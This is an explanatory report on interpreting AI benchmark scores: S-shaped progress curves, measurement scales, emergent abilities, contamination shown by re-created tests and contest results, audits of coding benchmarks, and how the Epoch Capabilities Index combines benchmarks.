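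These tests are also young, or have recently changed. In June 2026 the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 88.0%. By September developers were reporting results on version 4.0, where the best score was 57.9%. The score on the older version of OSWorld was 85.4% in June, and Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The lower scores are on new versions of the tests, so they don't show that models got worse.

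Terminal-Bench Science, which uses the same approach for scientific work, shows that a new test may not stay hard for long. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 22.4% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% in September.

### Open research problems as tests

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Mathematics already has many such tasks in its unsolved problems, and developers have begun to report results on them alongside benchmark scores. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had helped lower the number to 186.

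An unsolved problem has no existing answer that could have been in the training data, and no human-written answer key that might be wrong. But developers can announce successes without mentioning the problems their model failed to solve, so a list of discoveries can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Epoch AI tested Astra on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them in the main run, a score of 3% according to the software company MindStudio. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, Astra solved three more in further attempts, for a total of five. The main run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

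## The shape of progress curves and the choice of scale

On most of the hard benchmarks released since 2023, scores stayed low for a while, climbed steeply and then flattened near the top. A typical benchmark produces this S-shaped curve even if the models tested on it improve at a constant rate, so a steep stretch on one chart is weak evidence that AI progress has accelerated.

### Why steady improvement gives an S-shaped curve

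The tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. In the simplest case, a model solves every task below its capability level and fails every task above it, so its score is the share of tasks below that level. A weak model solves only a few of the easiest tasks. As models improve, they reach the middle of the difficulty range, where most of the tasks are, and each small improvement adds many correct answers. After that, only the hardest tasks remain, and the score rises slowly again.

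*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope, α, is smaller when the tasks vary more in difficulty, so a benchmark whose tasks range from easy to very hard has a shallower curve than one whose tasks are all about equally hard.

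The table shows two invented benchmarks that models take as their capability rises by exactly one unit a year. Both have the same difficulty, but α is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

| Year | Wide spread of difficulty | Narrow spread of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% |
| 4 | 38% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 62% | 88% |
| 7 | 73% | 98% |
| 9 | 88% | 100% |

The score on the first benchmark takes eight years to rise from 12% to 88%, and the score on the second takes two. Someone who saw only the second column might conclude that a breakthrough happened around year 5. Epoch AI, which fits a curve of this kind to each benchmark in its index, treats a steep slope as a sign that the benchmark will saturate quickly.

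Real benchmarks can have lumpier curves. If about half the tasks are easy and the rest are very hard, the score stalls near 50% and then rises again. This may explain some of the late bursts that Ott and colleagues found.

Models also don't all pass the tasks in the same order. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath in late 2025, when one Gemini 3 model seemed to do better on the easier tiers and another on the hardest. If a model suddenly solves 60 more problems on such a test, the total score doesn't show whether it has become much better at mathematics or has learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

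### Measuring the same gain on different scales

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 60% in one year. Some years later, it rises from 90% to 95% in one year and from 95% to 99% in the next. Whether progress has slowed depends on the scale used to measure it.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Log-odds | Elo-type rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 | 70 |
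| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 130 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 80% | 1.65 | 287 |

The last gain is less than half the first in percentage points but four times as large in log-odds. The first gain, from 50% to 60%, is 0.41 in log-odds, because the log-odds of a 50% score are zero and those of a 60% score are ln(60/40), or 0.41. The ratings are calculated by treating each question as an opponent that the model either beats or loses to, so they equal the log-odds multiplied by about 174.

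Percentage points are the natural choice if every additional solved task is worth the same. For a company with 1,000 customer requests, the first improvement lets the model handle 100 more of them, and the last lets it handle 40 more. If each mistake is expensive, the error rate matters more, and the last improvement cuts mistakes from 50 to 10.

Log-odds are more useful for estimating how fast the models themselves are improving. If scores follow a logistic curve and capability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, so a bend in the line suggests that the pace has changed. But near the top of the scale, log-odds are very sensitive to small differences in score. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, going from 196 correct answers to 197 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than going from 50% to 60% does.

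The measured gain also depends on the benchmark's ceiling. If errors in the answer key limit scores to 99.5% and the calculation allows for this, the gain in log-odds from 95% to 99% is 2.24 instead of 1.65. Small mistakes in estimating the ceiling can therefore make progress appear to accelerate just before a benchmark saturates.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch AI launched its composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so by that conversion the time horizon grew about sixteenfold between them. Progress that looks linear on the ECI therefore looks exponential when measured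 by time horizon.

Some patterns appear on more than one scale. On OTIS Mock AIME, progress slowed after late 2024 in both percentage points and log-odds. The four-month climb of late 2024 was far larger than the 18-point gain of the next eight months, and the log-odds gains were 3.75 and 1.32. The second log-odds gain would be somewhat larger if the test's ceiling is below 100%.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

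Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these scales can settle how fast AI is improving. Measuring whether the pace of progress has doubled requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but the gaps between scores don't necessarily measure how much better one model is than another. If one student answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be odd to call that student 50% better. Converting the scores to odds doesn't help much. The first student's odds of a correct answer are 3 to 2 and the second's are 2 to 3, a ratio of 2.25, but there is no more reason to think the first student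 is 2.25 times as good.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, which in theory makes a rise from 100 to 110 as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this linearity comes from assuming that all benchmarks have the same kind of S-shaped curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the benchmark scores determine only the order of the models.

Suppose four successive models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we replace each capability C with e^C, the values become about 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, and steady progress becomes exponential. If we also adjust the curve relating capability to score on each benchmark, every model's predicted scores stay the same, so benchmark results can't show which scale is right.

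Choosing a different curve for all the benchmarks at once matters less. According to a footnote in Lewis's essay, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at the bottom and top. The two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so they fit about equally well. Lewis expects the broad trend to look similar with either. Chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks may each need a curve of a different shape, which is the harder problem.

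Time horizons are measured in hours, a real unit, so Vaintrob counts them among the more natural measures. Lewis thinks that treating them as a measure of capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase is larger than all of Opus 4.5's time horizon, so by this measure a single update would count as more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

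Lewis suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A model that handled steadily harder tasks would then have an exponentially growing time horizon. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't an objection to using time horizons for what they directly measure. For example, a company deciding which tasks to hand over to a model may well want to know how long those tasks take its staff.

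The best reply to Lewis, made by a reader in the comments under the essay, is that a scale can be useful even if its steps can't be proven equal. Scientists and engineers look for available measurements that predict the outcomes they need, and keep checking whether the predictions hold. The reader adds that even temperature is less simple than it looks, because cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

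Some evidence suggests that a composite scale passes this test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six benchmarks had a higher R² than the composite scale, but none of them had more than 13 models to compare.

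So the composite scale contains information that most single benchmarks lack. But this doesn't fully answer Lewis, because time horizons also come from fitting logistic curves to success rates, and the two measures could share a distortion. Such a distortion would matter for the apparent speed-up in 2024. Another commenter on the essay calls the two measures the same thing in different units. Their agreement is good evidence that the composite scale is useful for prediction, but much weaker evidence that its steps are equal.

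Some measures of speed don't depend on whether a scale has equal steps. If an open-weight model matches a leading model's score ten months after that model came out, the delay is ten months whether the chart shows percentages, log-odds or ratings. Vaintrob recommends comparisons of this kind, including how quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls. They can still mislead if the benchmark is saturated or contaminated.

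### Sudden jumps as models get larger

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) claim that some abilities appear abruptly. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a chart of scores against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), performance stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above chance.

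GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. Their MMLU scores also rose sharply above a certain amount of compute. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that a different design might be needed, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the training compute.

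Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation for many of these jumps in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for a five-digit answer.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
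|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The first two columns change in equal steps, while the gains in the last column grow from 5 points to 26. Scores on a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying skill has improved smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from the share of answers that were exactly right to roughly the number of wrong digits. The jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models performed above chance. This is easy to miss on a small test, because a model that gets one question in 1,000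 right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect for a different reason. A model gets a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so on a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. If the hidden scores for many questions pass the threshold at about the same time, the benchmark score jumps.

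Schaeffer and colleagues found that these two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. They also deliberately turned smooth improvement in image-recognition models into a seemingly sudden ability by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

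That is strong evidence that scoring can produce jumps, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show scoring produces all of them. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat.

Researchers also disagree about how to define a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points out that four successively larger models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold for emergence. Most people would see an abrupt change between the last two.

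### Which jumps survive a change of scoring

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of their 12 tests, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, it was no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

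Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, using the probability the model gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, so a threshold in the scoring can't explain a jump. The flat stretch and the turning point remained. With another continuous measure, the Brier score, small models seemed to improve earlier, but only up to the level they could have reached by giving all four options equal probability.

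After the turning point, however, performance climbed steadily rather than leaping from failure to mastery. The curve still had a bend, because performance had not improved before that point. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the takeoffs on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, remained under a continuous measure.

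Models trained in the same way can differ sharply by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models trained identically from different random starting points. When the models added numbers longer than those in training, their results fell into distinct clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a jump in performance even if the chance of a successful training run rises gradually with size.

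A few thresholds come from a model's architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, regardless of the scoring method. This shows that real thresholds can exist, but not how common they are on ordinary benchmarks, where a model can often solve a problem in more than one way.

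Smoother scoring also isn't always more informative. A sum with four of its five digits correct is still wrong, and could be out by 10,000. Snell and colleagues argue that in many practical settings the outcome that matters is all-or-nothing. If programs run only when every line is correct, a model's programs may become useful quite suddenly, even if the model has been making steadily fewer mistakes.

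These experiments mostly compare models of different sizes trained in similar ways, so they provide little evidence about the jumps that came when developers changed the training method or the scaffold, as they did with reasoning models.

### Why the flat start is hard to forecast

The shape of the curve makes forecasting hardest when a benchmark is new and models fail nearly all of it. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the best model gets one right this year and two right next year. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, models will reach 50% about 6.6 years after that. If next year's model got four questions right instead of two, the forecast would fall to 2.8 years. A model with a true success rate of 1% gets four or more right about one time in seven, so luck alone could easily cause the difference.

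A difference of two correct answers changes the forecast much less in the middle of the curve. If scores on the same test rise from 80 correct answers to 114, the same method predicts that they will reach 90% after another 2.8 years. If they rise to 116 instead, the forecast is 2.6 years.

More questions would reduce the noise, but if every model scores exactly at chance, the results still don't show how far away the steep part of the curve is or how steep it will be. The same problem affects estimates of how hard new benchmarks are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most of the scores come from the flat beginning of the curve.

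Snell and colleagues tried to predict the point at which models start improving on a task by giving small models extra training on that task. The extra training made improvement start at a lower level of general ability, and more training data lowered that level further. They measured how the level changed with the amount of data and used this to estimate where improvement would start for a model that saw only a few examples in its prompt. They tested the method on four benchmarks where that point was already known, and in some cases it worked with models that had used only a quarter of the computing needed to reach it.

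This helps with a problem that simple extrapolation can't solve, but it gives fairly short notice. It also requires suitable training examples and access to the models, which outside forecasters often lack for the hardest new tests. For ARC-AGI-3, they had little evidence in March 2026 beyond a best score of 0.5%.

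## Re-created tests and how much of the measured gain is real

A benchmark score can rise because models have become more capable or because they are too closely fitted to that benchmark's questions, and the score alone can't show which. The most direct check is to write a new test using the same method as the old one, run the same models on both and compare the results.

Such a comparison can show whether scores are too high, whether models are in the wrong order, and whether the trend over time is wrong. These errors don't always occur together, since a test can inflate every score and still rank the models correctly.

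### How to read the gap between two tests

Models usually score lower on a re-created test than on the original. One possible reason is contamination. Another is that developers overfit to the original test by trying many versions of a system and keeping the one that happens to do best on it. The re-created test may also be harder.

Deveci and Ataman point out that scores can drop on a newer benchmark either because the test is harder or because contamination had inflated the old scores. A deliberately harder successor, such as ARC-AGI-2, can't separate these causes. A re-created copy of the old test is more informative because its designers try to keep the difficulty the same.

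It helps to run many models from different years, as in this invented example.

| Model | Old test | Copy that is harder | Copy that is equally hard, with growing overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Middle | 65% | 55% | 62% |
| Newest | 80% | 73% | 68% |

A re-created test that is harder than the original lowers every model's score. If overfitting has built up over the years, the newest models' scores drop the most, because their developers had the most time to adapt to the old test. But if overfitting raised all the old scores by the same amount, the drops would look like those caused by a harder test, so comparing the drops of older and newer models can miss it.

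### Copies of two image tests

This method became well known through studies of image-recognition systems from the 2010s. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) re-created a test of small photographs in ten categories and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on the new version. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to ImageNet.

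For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the collection its designers had used, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Online workers then followed the original instructions to pick out the photographs that showed the right object.

| Test | Model | Original | Copy | Drop in points |
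|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | early neural network (cuda-convnet) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

These ImageNet scores count only a system's first guess. With five guesses, as in the yearly contest, the best model's score fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. Chance can't explain such drops, since sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Growing overfitting is also a poor explanation, because the newest models lost the least.

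Recht and colleagues suspected that the copies were slightly harder than the originals. They built three versions of the ImageNet copy from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, and found that scores depended heavily on which photographs they chose. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original when the copy used the photographs that workers had picked most often, but 12 points lower on the version meant to match the original most closely.

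Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to this matching. Recht and colleagues had matched photographs by the share of workers who picked them, but usually only about ten workers saw each photograph, so luck affected the score. Most unfiltered Flickr photographs are fairly poor examples, so one that eight out of ten workers picked probably got that score partly by luck. An ImageNet photograph with the same score had already passed a similar check years earlier and was more likely to be a good example, so matching the two made the copy harder.

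Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If n workers judge each photograph, a share n/(n + α + β) of the copy has the intended difficulty and the rest is like the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe how clear the pool's photographs are. With both constants set to 2, as in one of their illustrations, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

They then had 40 workers judge each photograph. On average, workers picked the original photographs 85.2% of the time and those in the copy 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues attributed 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop to selection, which left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Overfitting and other differences between the tests could each account for some of that remainder. Most of the apparent five-year loss therefore came from how Recht and colleagues built the copy.

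### A copy of a school mathematics test

Contamination is a more serious worry with language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with GSM1k, a new set of word problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote the problems without AI help, and others solved them independently to check the answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

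The old and new tests seem to be about equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they spotted the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data predates GSM8K, but the results are weak evidence about difficulty, at least for GPT-2, which solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

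| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (long-context version) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

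Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on the originals, while the frontier models of 2024 did about equally well on both. The results for individual models are less reliable. With a different prompt, the drop shrank to 2.3 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct, disappeared for Phi-3 Medium, and grew to 3.5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Contamination seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, a sign that they may have been trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training method may have leaked information about how to solve the problems. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems,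 yet these models showed almost no drop.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered the data for that model alone.

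However, GSM8K was too easy to reveal much inflation in frontier models. A model that solves 92% of new problems can gain at most 8 points from having seen the original ones. If it had memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, its score would be only about 2 points higher, which is hard to distinguish from chance on tests of this size.

### New contest problems and altered questions

Scores on harder tests can be more inflated. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event. A model released before a contest can't have trained on its problems, though it may have trained on similar ones that were already online. The 2025 results cover more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven contests.

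One study looked for contamination in older problems by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME contest. Because the two editions may differ in difficulty, the study used human contestants' scores as a reference. If a model's 2025 score would place it in the top 5% of contestants, for example, its 2024 score should do the same. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than their 2025 ranking implied, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher.

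The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less famous university-run contest whose problems are probably less common in training data. This is evidence that contamination raised the AIME scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, and the 2024 set may have suited AI models better than people. That would raise many models' scores together, so the number of models above the line is weaker evidence than it seems. But a favorable set of problems can't easily explain why QwQ-Preview-32B was so far from the rest.

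New contests aren't completely free of contamination either. Balunovic and colleagues found online problems similar to eight from AIME 2025, mostly easier ones, and to one from HMMT 2025. Many of the highest scores also come from models released months after the contests, when the problems were already public.

Altering old questions is easier than waiting for new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Srivastava and colleagues that turns each question into a small program that generates different numbers each time it runs. Its results suggested substantial contamination on the MATH benchmark in 2024, even among frontier models. A model that solves the original but fails when the numbers change has probably memorised something. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers in GSM1k.

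Balunovic and colleagues object that a model can still do better on altered problems by remembering the solution method. This matters more for contest problems, where finding the method is most of the difficulty, than for school arithmetic, where solvers are expected to know it already.

Some designers keep their questions private, as with FrontierMath, but then outsiders can't check them. Balunovic and colleagues also complain that only some organisations get access. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate too. LiveBench instead publishes its questions and keeps adding new ones, in fields including mathematics, data analysis and coding.

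### Two audits of coding tests

Audits of existing tasks provide some of the most detailed evidence in coding. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the automatic tests required details of the code that the task description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention. One description, for example, covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check for three because the original programmer fixed all three at once.

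Unlike such tests, which make scores too low, exposure to the answers inflates scores. The tasks come from public projects that many developers use as training data. To check for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact fix, including line numbers.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure adds. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, slightly more than the record rose over the preceding six months. Earlier record-holders may have solved many of the same tasks, so that rise could still be real. Exposure may also have helped on ordinary tasks, in which case the inflation is larger.

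OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. The same kind of questioning had found less evidence that models had already seen these tasks, and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, and a review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200.

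Some of these faults don't lower scores. In 9.4% of all tasks, the human reviewers judged that the main problem was tests so lenient that they could pass an incomplete repair. About 25% of all tasks have other faults that could block a correct solution, which implies a maximum score of about 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so either the reviewers were too strict about some tasks, or models passed them by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

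### Whether the ranking is wrong

Models ranked in much the same order on the original image tests and the copies. AlexNet, for example, came 64th on both the original ImageNet test and its copy, and the best model on the original came third on the copy. The top models scored so close together that such small changes in rank mean little.

GSM1k shows that overfitting can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Math-Shepherd scored slightly above the much larger Llama 3 70B on GSM8K (82.6% to 81.7%) but well below it on GSM1k's new problems (75.4% to 80.6%). The order also reversed with the other prompt, so the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain it.

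Model rankings on new problems mostly agree across contests. Balunovic and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, another university contest. But a single model can still rank very differently from one contest to another. Among the 12 models in their main comparison, GLM 4.5 had the second-highest score on AIME and the ninth-highest on CMIMC. Luck may account for some of that difference, since one contest had 30 problems and the other 40.

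A benchmark can therefore usually separate strong models from weak ones even when its scores are inflated. It is much less reliable for comparing two models a few points apart, especially if one developer has prepared for the test more than the other.

### Whether the trend is wrong

Because constant inflation leaves a trend unchanged, the question is whether models gained as much on the copies as on the originals.

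From AlexNet to the best model, ImageNet accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original test and 28.2 points on the re-created test. Across all the models, Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.1 points on the re-created one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. They took this as evidence against growing overfitting.

Part of that advantage comes from the percentage scale, because scores on the harder copy had more room to rise. In log-odds, the gain between the same two ImageNet models was 1.32 on the original and 1.20 on the copy. Between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, it was 2.08 and 1.82. By this measure, the gains on the copies were about 10% smaller. Engstrom and colleagues' correction for difficulty also lowers the ImageNet figure from about 1.1 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. The copies therefore show that most of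 the measured progress was real, but not that real progress was faster than measured.

The gains on school mathematics were mostly real too, even among models that had overfitted. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 14.1% on GSM8K, and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.2%, which is 61 points higher. On the new problems, the gap was 57 points. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 17 points on the old problems and 18 on the new ones.

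Scores in contest mathematics have risen too much for the suspected contamination to explain. On HMMT 2025, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, and Grok 4, released in 2025, scored 92.5%. Even if Grok 4's score were 20 points too high, the gain would be more than 60 points in about a year.

The trend in coding is harder to judge. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the faulty tasks were in the test throughout, so the faults alone can't explain the rise. But models may have become better at guessing what the faulty tests require, or been trained on more of the solutions. The estimates for ImageNet and GSM8K came from running the same models on matched sets of old and new tasks, which the audits didn't do.

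Even a perfect copy of a test measures only the skill the original measured. A developer who trains a model on thousands of similar word problems can raise its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k by the same amount. Comparing the two scores will then show no overfitting, even if the model has improved at nothing else.

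## How composite indices join many benchmarks into one number

Comparing models on many different benchmarks should show when one has improved only at school arithmetic, but few models have been run on the same benchmarks. Developers drop old benchmarks, and hardly anyone runs new ones on old models. A composite index combines the scores each model does have into one number, so it has to adjust for how hard those benchmarks were.

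### Why a plain average fails

Averaging scores without allowing for test difficulty can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. In Epoch AI's score table, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 82% on GSM8K and 3% on OTIS Mock AIME, an average of 42.5%. Claude Opus 4, a frontier model from May 2025, scored 42% on OTIS Mock AIME and 5% on FrontierMath (with extended reasoning switched off), an average of 23.5%. Claude Opus 4 scored 39 points higher on OTIS Mock AIME, the one test they share, but Llama 3.1 8B has the higher average because GSM8K is easier than FrontierMath.

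Comparing models only on the tests they share would solve this case, but many pairs of models share none. No model in the table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME links the two tests, because some models took it and GSM8K, while others took it and FrontierMath. The link to GSM8K is weak on its own, because only five models took both tests and they all scored between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Including more benchmarks in the index creates more links between tests.

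### How shared results link the tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* turns such links into a scale by fitting its logistic curve to all the benchmarks at once. The curve predicts a model's score from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope (α). With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability and 88% on one that is two units easier.

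Suppose three invented tests, A, B and C, all have a slope of 1. One model scores 88% on A and 50% on B, so B is two units harder than A. A second model scores 88% on B and 50% on C, so C is two units harder than B, and the second model is two units more capable than the first. The second model never took A, but its capability is four units above A's difficulty, so the formula predicts it would score 98% on A.

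Real scores never agree this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. The paper's data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From these, a computer estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. It takes a few seconds to find the values that make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

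The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope wouldn't change them either. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

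Neither release dates nor training compute enter the calculation. If estimated capability rises over time, the method hasn't assumed that it would.

### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach for the ECI, which ranks Google's models among others. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

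The formula is the same, but the fitting method has changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which finds the range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have produced the scores. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible capability values, and the published 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of them.

The Bayesian version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and sets the noise lower near the ends of the scale. If scores typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, they scatter by about 4 points around an expected 95%. But the curve is so flat at 95% that a score there provides only about a fifth as much information about capability as a score of 50% on the same test.

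To be included, a model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation. The original paper required only results on at least four benchmarks, whatever the scores. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those outside the 10–90% range.

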